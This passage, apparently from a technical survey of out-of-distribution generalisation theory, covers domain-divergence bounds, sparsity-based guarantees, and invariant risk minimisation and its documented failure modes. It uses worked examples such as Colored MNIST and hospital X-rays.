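We can redescribe the photos in the same way. Suppose we describe each photo by the pixel colour $y$ and by $z = x \oplus y$, instead of by $x$ and $y$. The XOR rule is now "answer $z$", and the intended rule is "answer $z \oplus y$". A learner that prefers rules with a single variable would now choose the wrong rule, although it would choose the intended one if the same photos were described by $x$ and $y$.

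Nobody expects a real network to confuse cats and dogs because of one pixel. But the data support both rules equally, so if the network succeeds, it does so because its defaults suit the task. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success depends on which rules the learner favours by default, even when the distributions, the sample and the set of candidate rules are all fixed.

### Bounding the test error

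An older approach makes no assumption about the learner's defaults. It asks how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to the candidate rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set $H$ of rules for a task with two classes, and prove that every rule $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

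The first term on the right is the error rate on the training distribution. The second is a measure of divergence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \bigl|\Pr_P[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\bigr|.$$

The half-divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in $H$, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. The third term, $\lambda = \min_{h \in H}[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$, is the lowest combined error that a single rule in $H$ can achieve on the two distributions. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in $H$ does well on both distributions, so there is little reason to expect a rule that works on the training data to work on the test data.

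To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The test error of $h$ is therefore at most the test error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the rules disagree on test inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most the half-divergence. The rules disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the training error were 5%, the half-divergence 10% and $\lambda$ 4%, the test error would be at most 19%.

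The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ improves on the total variation distance, which reaches its maximum when a single pixel changes. If no rule in $H$ uses the pixel, the change has no effect on $d_{H\Delta H}$. But neural networks can use any pixel. The rules $x$ and $x \oplus y$ never disagree on photos with a red pixel and always disagree on photos with a yellow one, so the half-divergence is 1. The bound then allows a test error of 100%, even though the intended rule is perfect on both distributions and $\lambda$ is 0. Aaronson and colleagues see this as a serious weakness, because the bound is uninformative in a case that almost everybody considers easy.

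The bound is still correct, and in this case it is as tight as it could be, because it covers every rule in $H$ and one of them, the XOR rule, goes from no errors in training to 100% errors in testing. A more useful guarantee has to distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without test labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether a review was positive or negative. They trained on reviews of other products and tested on reviews of clothing. Training on more distant kinds of product gave higher test errors, as the theory predicts. However, the bound was useless as a numerical guarantee. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was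 well above 1/2, and the divergence in the theorem is at least as large as this estimate.

Estimating $\lambda$ requires test labels, and anybody with enough of them would not need training data from elsewhere. For the reviews, the researchers treated $\lambda$ as negligible because the same rule, counting positive and negative words, should work for every product. This judgement is sensible, but it relies on knowing how people write reviews. They also worked out when labelled test data make the other data unnecessary. With values close to those of the review task, the bound implies that it is better to ignore the other products entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews, however many reviews of other products are available.

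### Plausible assumptions that are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what learners must assume when they receive labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are sufficient, as the bound suggests. Many researchers instead assume covariate shift, meaning that $P(y|x)$ stays the same. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only a small divergence, or with only a small $\lambda$, is not sufficient for any learner.

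The proofs use examples in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and each candidate rule is a threshold, with inputs below it labelled positive and inputs above it labelled negative. In the example for covariate shift combined with a small divergence, the training inputs lie at odd multiples of some tiny distance and are all negative, while the test inputs lie at the even multiples in between and are all positive. Threshold rules can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so none has two different labels. But the best threshold for the training data gets nearly every test input wrong. A learner that guessed "positive" would have been just as wrong if the test inputs had been negative, and nothing in its data distinguishes the two cases.

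The example is artificial, but the problem is common. When there are far more possible inputs than samples, as with X-rays, the same input is unlikely to appear in both training and testing. Almost any labelling of the two datasets is then consistent with covariate shift.

A second example has a small $\lambda$ and a large divergence. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are positive except between 0.7 and 0.9. All the test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. ERM puts the threshold at 0.7, because this misclassifies 10% of the training data, whereas calling everything positive misclassifies 20%. ERM therefore calls every test input negative. The classical correction for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples to resemble the test inputs. If the test inputs are positive, like the training inputs in that range, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero. If they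 are negative, it increases the error from zero to 100%.

The learner's data are the same in both cases. Covariate shift can also hold in both, if the test inputs again fall between the training inputs rather than coinciding with them. One threshold has a combined error of at most 20% in either case, and narrowing the intervals can make this arbitrarily small. The half-divergence is 0.9, and no learner can compensate for it.

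### Test cases that are rare in training

Aaronson and colleagues start from a measure of how rare in training a common kind of test case can be. The weight ratio, which they take from earlier work, is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E) \ge \varepsilon} \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

Here $E$ ranges over all events with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under the test distribution. If some kind of image makes up 40% of the test data but only 2% of the training data, the ratio for that event is 0.05, so $\rho$ is at most 0.05.

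Suppose that one true rule labels both distributions perfectly, that it belongs to the set of candidates, and that the learner finds a candidate that fits all its training examples. Any candidate that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the test distribution is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon\rho$ of inputs from the training distribution, so enough training data will include an example that it gets wrong. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the learner has to rule out every candidate with a training error of 0.5% or more, compared with 10% or more if the two distributions were the same. This takes roughly 20 times as many examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

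The ratio gives sensible results for mild shifts. If half of a hospital's patients are women and the test set contains only women, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the learner needs about twice as many examples. But if an event never occurs in training and has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ in testing, $\rho$ is zero and no amount of data is sufficient. A yellow pixel and an image from a new scanner are both such events. Aaronson and his co-authors concede that most cases of practical interest may be like this.

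### Rules that use few features

They solve this by describing each input by $n$ separate features and requiring the distributions to match on only a few of them. A rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ features. In their model of the grue puzzle, the two features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the kind of stone, so it is 1-sparse. The grue rule also uses the time, so it is 2-sparse.

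Suppose the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and the learner considers only $k$-sparse rules. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs a number of training examples of order

$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules on $k$ features, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term $k \log n$ appears because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

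With this many examples, with high probability, every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits the training data has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every test distribution in which all the features that $f$ or $h$ uses have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way, even if this makes the total variation distance between the training and test distributions 1.

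Whether $h$ and $f$ agree on an input depends only on the features in $A$. If these features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often in both, so the ordinary guarantee for the training distribution also holds for the test distribution.

It is not enough for the distributions to match on the features that the true rule uses, because the learned rule may use others. The proportion of cats and dogs can stay the same while the colour of the pixel, which the XOR rule also uses, changes. The theorem therefore does not exclude the XOR rule if $k$ is 2 or more. It guarantees that $x \oplus y$ will work on test photos with the same joint distribution of animals and pixel colours, and that $x$ will work on a much wider set of photos. Sparsity helps because a rule that uses fewer features can fail in fewer ways, but the learner must still prefer the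 sparsest rule that fits to get the intended answer.

The condition need not hold exactly. If the weight ratio on the features in $A$ is at least $r$, the learner needs about $1/r$ times as many examples. Things get worse if no sparse rule labels the data perfectly. The error bound is then

$$R_Q(h) \le \frac{\text{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest training error that any candidate can achieve. With an opt of 5%, a $\lambda$ of 12% and an $r$ of 0.5, the guarantee is only 34% plus $\varepsilon$. It also contains $\lambda$ again, with the same need for test labels to estimate it.

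### An illustration with census data

In an appendix, Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparser models perform better under a real shift. They used American census data from 2024 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training on 81,451 people in California and testing on 58,797 in Texas. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features researchers normally use for this task. They fitted logistic regressions with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and varied its strength to get models that used between 8 and about 702 columns. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

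| Active columns (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 columns. Models with more columns than this also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. However, somebody without labels from Texas would have gained little from knowing the best number of columns. Choosing the model that did best on held-out Californians gives about 449 columns and 86.2% accuracy in Texas, 0.6 percentage points below the maximum.

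The large drop comes at the end, where the penalty is very weak. The last two settings had almost the same number of columns, 701 and 702, but average accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, so the number of columns probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The paper claims only an association. It compared the columns one at a time, but the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

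### Who chooses the features

Unlike pixels, census columns are natural features, because people designed them to record separate facts. No small set of pixels determines whether a photo shows a cat, so the intended rule may depend on tens of thousands of them, and a rule that also depends on the top-left pixel is almost as sparse.

Aaronson and his co-authors partly address this with *subspace juntas*, which are rules of the form $g(Wx)$. The matrix $W$ reduces the $n$ input numbers to $k$ weighted sums, and $g$ uses only those sums. Average brightness, for example, depends on every pixel but is a single weighted sum. The guarantee now requires the distributions to match on the weighted sums that the true rule and the learned rule use. Rotating the coordinates preserves this kind of sparsity, which is useful because the first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs in a similar way.

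However, for the broad class of juntas that the paper analyses, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. The function $g$ also needs restrictions. Even if $g$ is one fixed square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, a learner can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points by choosing the direction in which to apply it.

Juntas do not solve Goodman's problem either. They remain equally simple under linear changes of description, but replacing $x$ with $x \oplus y$ is not linear. The account's first assumption is that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound, and this assumption has to rule out the "grue" description. This is plausible for humans with similar senses and concepts. It is much less clear for a network that learns its features from the training data, since those features may already include the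 hospital.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, replace the count of features with a general measure of complexity $R$. They assume that the true model is the simplest of the models with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. They prove that if the true model is simpler than every alternative by a fixed margin, a learner with a suitable penalty on complexity approaches the true model's accuracy on the test distribution at a rate of about $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of examples.

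Their motivating experiment used a small network that had to copy three numbers. The training inputs were clustered around four corners of a cube, and the network also copied correctly near the other four. The researchers then trained other networks to copy at the first four corners and give wrong outputs at the rest. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights, so a preference for small weights would have selected the intended rule.

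But copying is an unusually simple task, and the size of the weights depends on how the data are coded. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lets the network compute the same function with first-layer weights 255 times smaller. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure $R$ in advance, and this choice is the same kind of assumption as the choice of features.

### Checking the condition before deployment

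Once a model exists, its developers can in principle find out which features it uses. If they also have unlabelled test inputs, they can compare how those features are distributed in the training and test data. This might reveal that the model uses a pixel that has changed colour.

Passing the check is not enough, because the condition also covers the features that the true rule uses. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for a chest tube, and 5% of patients have one at both the training hospital and a new hospital. At the training hospital, all patients with collapsed lungs have tubes, and no other patients do. At the new one, the tubes are there to drain fluid, and none of the patients with tubes has a collapsed lung. The model's only feature has the same distribution at both hospitals, but at the new one the model is wrong about every patient with a tube. The joint distribution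 of tubes and collapsed lungs has changed, and measuring that change requires knowing which patients have collapsed lungs.

The check would be hard even with a complete list of the relevant features. Forty yes-or-no features have about a trillion possible combinations, so no realistic dataset could show that each combination is as common in one place as in the other. One can compare features individually or in pairs, but the theorem requires more. If the hospital that will use the model has not yet been chosen, there are no test inputs to compare.

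In such cases, somebody has to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that a good assumption should be precise, lead to a performance guarantee, and be one that an expert in the field can assess for a particular task. Their impression was that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements. The condition on features is easier for an expert to assess than the divergence or $\lambda$. A radiologist can say whether a diagnosis should depend on the lungs or on the metal marker, and whether a new scanner changes how lungs look, but would have no intuition about the largest gap in disagreement between two neural networks. The radiologist cannot say whether the network has followed the lungs or the marker, and one hospital's scans may never distinguish these two possibilities. Some definitions therefore require training data from several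 domains.

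## Definitions that rely on several training domains

Scans from several hospitals can show which clues are unreliable. Suppose one style of marker goes with pneumonia 80% of the time at one hospital and 90% at another, while infected lungs look the same at both. The marker is then the less trustworthy clue, because its link to pneumonia varies between hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another.

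These definitions require the learner to know which domain each example came from. Pooling and shuffling the data, as in ordinary training, loses that information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, came from different writers, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Splitting shuffled data at random does not help, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can do harm. If X-rays were divided by whether the patient later received antibiotics, nearly every scan in one group would be labelled positive, whatever the lungs looked like.

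Having several domains also lets us define the goal of generalisation formally. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ be the training domains, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ the larger set of domains in which the model should work, and $R_e(f)$ the risk of model $f$ in domain $e$. To say that one model generalises better than another, we have to combine each model's risks across domains into a single number, and there are several reasonable ways to do this.

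### Worst-domain, average and quantile risk

The *worst-domain risk* is the highest risk in any of the domains:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f).$$

The *average risk* requires a further assumption, that domains themselves are drawn at random from a probability distribution $D$, as patients are drawn at random from a hospital's population. The average risk is then $R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}[R_e(f)]$. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) cites *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) for this approach.

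*Quantile risk* is the lowest level that the risk stays within for a chosen share $\alpha$ of domains:

$$R_\alpha(f) = \min\{r : \Pr_{e \sim D}[R_e(f) \le r] \ge \alpha\}.$$

This is the target that Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose.

The three targets can each favour a different model. Here are three invented models with their accuracy in four equally likely domains:

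| Model | Accuracy in the four domains (%) | Average | Worst domain | Level reached in three of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98, 98, 70, 70 | **84** | 70 | 70 |
| B | 76, 76, 76, 76 | 76 | **76** | 76 |
| C | 85, 85, 85, 40 | 73.75 | 40 | **85** |

A company that wants the fewest errors over all four hospitals would choose A, if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients. A regulator responsible for the patients at each hospital might prefer B. C makes sense if every hospital tests the model before using it, since the fourth would then decline it. The best choice also depends on $\alpha$. If we ask for the level reached in two of the four domains, A is best, with 98%.

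The targets also differ in how much evidence they require. For the average, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality with domains in place of examples. With four randomly chosen test hospitals and 95% confidence, the margin for the average over all hospitals is 68 points, even if we know the accuracy at each of the four exactly. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 738 hospitals. For the quantile with $\alpha = 0.95$, we would need 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%.

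Without further assumptions, no number of randomly chosen domains is enough for the worst case, because the worst domain may be extremely rare. The result also depends heavily on which domains are included. Suppose we add a fifth hospital whose scans are so blurred that no model could exceed 40% there. All three models would then have a worst-domain accuracy of 40% or less, which is a poor guide to how well they do elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk before taking the maximum, but this requires someone to choose the baselines.

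### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues aim at the worst-domain risk, and their set of all domains is very large. It could even include a hypothetical one in which somebody has switched off the Sun. Their main example has three variables, which are easier to follow with names. Let $X_1$ be rainfall, $Y$ the level of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge in the river, all measured relative to their averages:

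$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. There are two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

Given equal amounts of data from both domains, ERM learns the rule $\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, which relies mostly on the gauge. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first and 0.96 in the second. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which uses only rainfall, has much larger errors, 10 and 20. But if the gauge sticks at one million in a new domain, the ERM rule's error is close to $10^{12}$, while the rainfall rule works as before. Since the set of all domains includes every possible fault of the gauge, the rainfall rule is the only linear rule with a finite worst-domain risk.

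The two training domains are enough to find the invariant predictor, which uses rainfall alone. Its best weight is 1 in both domains. When a predictor uses both rainfall and the gauge, their best weights are $1/11$ and $10/11$ in the first domain but $1/21$ and $20/21$ in the second.

Whether the rainfall rule is better in practice depends on the target. Suppose a broken gauge always reads 0. In a domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the ERM rule's error rises to 18.8, compared with 10 for the rainfall rule. On average, the ERM rule is still better unless the gauge is broken in more than about half of such domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, say that searching for invariant features is meant for the worst case, since ERM already addresses the expected risk.

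The set of all domains can also be too large to be useful. Arjovsky and colleagues state that if it contains every intervention that keeps the noise in $Y$ bounded and doesn't change the average of $Y$ given its direct causes, the rule with the best worst-case performance uses only those direct causes. For a river level, that rule can use rainfall, which is a direct cause. But when the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes the image, so no part of the image is a cause of the label. Taken literally, the result implies that the best rule would ignore the X-ray. To avoid this, whoever defines the set has to exclude the domains in which the disease looks different.

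### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) turns the search for a stable relation into a training objective. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features of the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

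For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every training domain where that value occurs. In the river example, a representation that keeps both variables fails the condition and one that keeps only rainfall passes. A representation that discards everything also passes, but it predicts badly, so the sum of the risks rules it out.

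The condition contains a separate optimisation problem for every domain, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(\Phi) + \gamma \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in any training domain. The weight $\gamma$ controls how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary training error.

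They tested the method on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset that they constructed as follows:

1. Give each image of a handwritten digit the label 0 if the digit is from 0 to 4, and 1 if it is from 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%, so that even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 20% and 10% in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain.

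Colour is thus a better predictor than the digit in both training domains, and in the test domain it is nearly always misleading. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Training method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came fairly close to the network that never saw any colours. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept those with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. The search for IRM's settings would have been impossible without labels from the test domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with random settings, using squared error, IRM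 still clearly beat ERM in the test domain. But selecting a model by the training domains alone would have picked one notably worse than a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two labels.

### A rule that passes the test and still uses colour

Kamath and colleagues also found that the penalty can accept the wrong rule even with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit class and the colour, and coded these and the label as $+1$ or $-1$. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. The table gives half the mean squared error of each rule.

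| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full condition works as intended. The scaling condition, which IRMv1 enforces as $\gamma$ becomes very large, leads to a worse result than ERM. Its rule outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both indicate $+1$, and 0.29 when the digit indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$. ERM's rule outputs 0.94 and 0.45 in these cases, so ERM's rule depends less on colour. All three learned rules predict the same labels, since the digit decides the sign of the output, and they differ only in confidence.

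The faulty rule passes because rescaling all its outputs together would not help in any domain, including the test domain. In some domains, its large outputs are too confident and its small ones not confident enough, and the two errors cancel. The full condition applies to each output separately. When the rule outputs 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in the first training domain, 0.93 in the second and 0 in the test domain. The two training averages are enough to reject the rule.

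Adding any number of training domains in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not solve the problem, because the scaling condition still selects the same rule. The failure was milder in experiments with real networks and digits, where IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well. IRM's disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processed colour separately from the digit.

Limited data adds another difficulty, because relations that are identical in two domains look slightly different in samples from them. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by taking three domains in which the digit indicated the wrong label exactly 25% of the time and changing the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour. After these changes, only the rule that always outputs 0 satisfied the scaling condition exactly. A moderate penalty tolerates such differences, but nobody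 knew a principled way to choose its size.

Even the full condition can lead to the wrong choice between two invariant rules. In another of their examples, one rule has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The other has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ across domains. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses the second rule, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst domain, no better than always answering 0. The second rule's loss varies because its feature takes informative values less often in some domains, even though the relation between feature and label is the same in all of them.

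### How many training domains are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each domain and ask how many domains IRM needs. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. All the features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training domains, apart from some exceptional cases.

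For example, suppose the two environmental features of an X-ray are the shape of the marker and the brightness of the image. At the first hospital, the marker feature averages $+1$ for patients with pneumonia and $-1$ for the others, and the brightness feature averages $+3$ and $-3$. At the second hospital, the marker feature averages $+3$ and $-3$, and the brightness feature $+1$ and $-1$. All the features have a variance of 1. The sum of the two features then averages $+4$ and $-4$ at both hospitals, with the same spread, so the best classifier that uses the sum is the same at both. IRM therefore accepts the sum as invariant and uses it as well as the lungs, because this gives a lower training error than using the lungs alone.

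At a third hospital where both features average $-1$ for pneumonia and $+1$ otherwise, the sum tends to indicate the wrong diagnosis. If the training domains had included this hospital, no combination of the two features would have passed. Each new domain rules out about one such combination.

This requirement is demanding because images can differ between domains in many ways. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024), for instance, trains on three domains at a time from PACS, a common benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In the linear model, three domains are enough for two environmental features.

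Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRMv1 can fail more badly when the input is a non-linear mixture. They construct a model that ignores the environmental features for inputs within a chosen radius of any training domain's centre and uses them, as ERM would, for all other inputs. In high dimensions, almost no training data lie outside that radius. With 1,000 environmental features and a suitable radius, the share is at most about 3 in $10^{14}$. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore close to zero, and the model seems invariant in any realistic sample. In a sufficiently distant domain, nearly all inputs lie outside the radius, so the model behaves like ERM. If the environmental features there also have a strong but reversed relationship with the label, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

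The theorem shows that such a model exists and scores almost perfectly on the objective, so a low penalty does not guarantee good performance in distant domains. It does not show that training will produce that model, and training on Colored MNIST produced a much better one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training domains cover the whole range of possible domains, one could expect ERM to do just as well.

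Kamath and colleagues identify a case in which almost any two training domains are enough to determine which representations satisfy the full condition in all domains. In this case, there are finitely many inputs and labels, and their probabilities depend on some underlying quantity through an analytic function (a very smooth function whose behaviour on any small interval fixes its behaviour everywhere). If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough. The guarantee therefore again depends on an assumption about domains that nobody has observed.

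### How much more can features vary elsewhere?

Ye and colleagues make this assumption explicit by measuring how much features vary. They consider classification with $K$ equally common classes and define a feature as any function $\phi$ that maps an input to a single number. They measure variation using a distance $\rho$ between distributions, such as the total variation distance.

The first quantity is the *variation* of a feature over a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$. It is the largest difference between two domains in how the feature is distributed within the same class:

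$$V(\phi, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{y} \sup_{e, e' \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\bigl(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\bigr).$$

The second is its *informativeness*, which measures how well the feature separates the classes. For each pair of classes, one takes the domain that separates them least and then averages over the pairs:

$$I(\phi, \mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{y \ne y'} \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\bigl(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^e \mid y')\bigr).$$

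In Colored MNIST, images with label 1 are red 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so colour has a variation of 0.1 over the training domains. Its informativeness is 0.6, because in the first domain 80% of images with label 1 are red but only 20% of those with label 0. The digit class has a variation of 0 and an informativeness of about 0.5. In the test domain, only 10% of images with label 1 are red, so including it raises the variation of colour to 0.8. The variation of the digit class stays at 0.

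The third step connects the training domains to all domains through an *expansion function* $s$. This is an increasing function with $s(x) \ge x$ that goes to 0 as $x$ goes to 0. A problem is *learnable* if there are an expansion function $s$ and a threshold $\delta$ such that every feature with $I(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}) \ge \delta$ satisfies

$$V(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le s\bigl(V(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}})\bigr).$$

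This means that an informative feature that varies little across the training domains must also vary little across the rest. The threshold excludes uninformative features, which may be stable in training by accident. For Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues derive a linear $s$ whose slope is the range of colour probabilities over all domains divided by the range over the training domains. For the domains above, the slope is $0.8/0.1 = 8$.

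They then bound the gap between the highest risk in any domain and the highest risk in any training domain. For a model whose last layer is linear, under a mild condition on the loss,

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f) - \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(f) \;\le\; O\bigl(s(V^{\sup})\bigr).$$

$V^{\sup}$ is the largest variation across the training domains of any weighted sum of the model's features, with the weights scaled to unit length. A weighted sum can vary even when no single feature does. For example, two features might each be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often in every domain but always agree in one domain and always disagree in another, so the distribution of their sum would differ between those domains. The bound also requires every weighted sum with unit-length weights to meet the informativeness threshold.

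For other models, the bound becomes $O\bigl(s(V^{\sup})^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}\bigr)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ now measures how quickly their distributions fall off. This bound can be very weak. If $\alpha = d$, the exponent is 1/4, so $s(V^{\sup}) = 0.01$ gives 0.32, before multiplying by a constant that depends on $d$. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so the dependence on $s$ is not just an artefact of the proof. For suitable expansion functions, they construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant times $s(V^{\sup})$, even for the best classifier with that variation.

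### When no expansion function exists

Ye and colleagues also describe a problem that is not learnable. In every training domain, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one. In every other domain, the colours are swapped. Background colour then has a variation of 0 over the training domains and an informativeness of 1, the highest possible value, so no usable threshold excludes it. Its variation over all domains is 1, so an expansion function would need $s(0) \ge 1$, but $s(0)$ must be 0.

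This is the red pixel problem again. All the training domains have the same distribution, so having several is no better than having one.

But a very small difference between training domains can make an unlearnable problem learnable. If the background colour is wrong for 1% of the images in one training domain and for none in another, the problem is learnable by the formula for Colored MNIST, with a slope of 100. A model that completely ignores colour has a guarantee, but a model whose features vary by 0.01 in training might have features that vary by 1 elsewhere. So knowing that a problem is learnable is of little use without knowing how steep $s$ is.

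The expansion function $s$ depends on unseen domains, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown in practice. They could derive it for Colored MNIST because they knew how the test domain had been generated. For Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, they plotted the variation of about two million features over the training domains against their variation over all domains, which required data from the unseen domain. They found no suitable curve when they included every feature, but found one when they kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15. One can draw an expansion function above any finite set of points as long as none has a training variation of exactly zero, so the plot is evidence about the shape of $s$ rather than proof that it exists, and it provides no evidence about a fifth style.

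The theory is still a useful guide to what a training method should aim for. Ye and colleagues choose among trained models by validation accuracy minus a multiple of the variation. The right multiple depends on $s$, so they estimate it from the spread of accuracy and of variation among the better models. Bai and colleagues also use variation and informativeness, which they call "separation". They train a network to place images of the same class close together, whatever their domain, and to keep different classes apart, and they prove that this limits the variation over the training domains. However, their informal statement of the error bound leaves out $s$, so readers can easily miss that low variation in training guarantees little if $s$ is steep.

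### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

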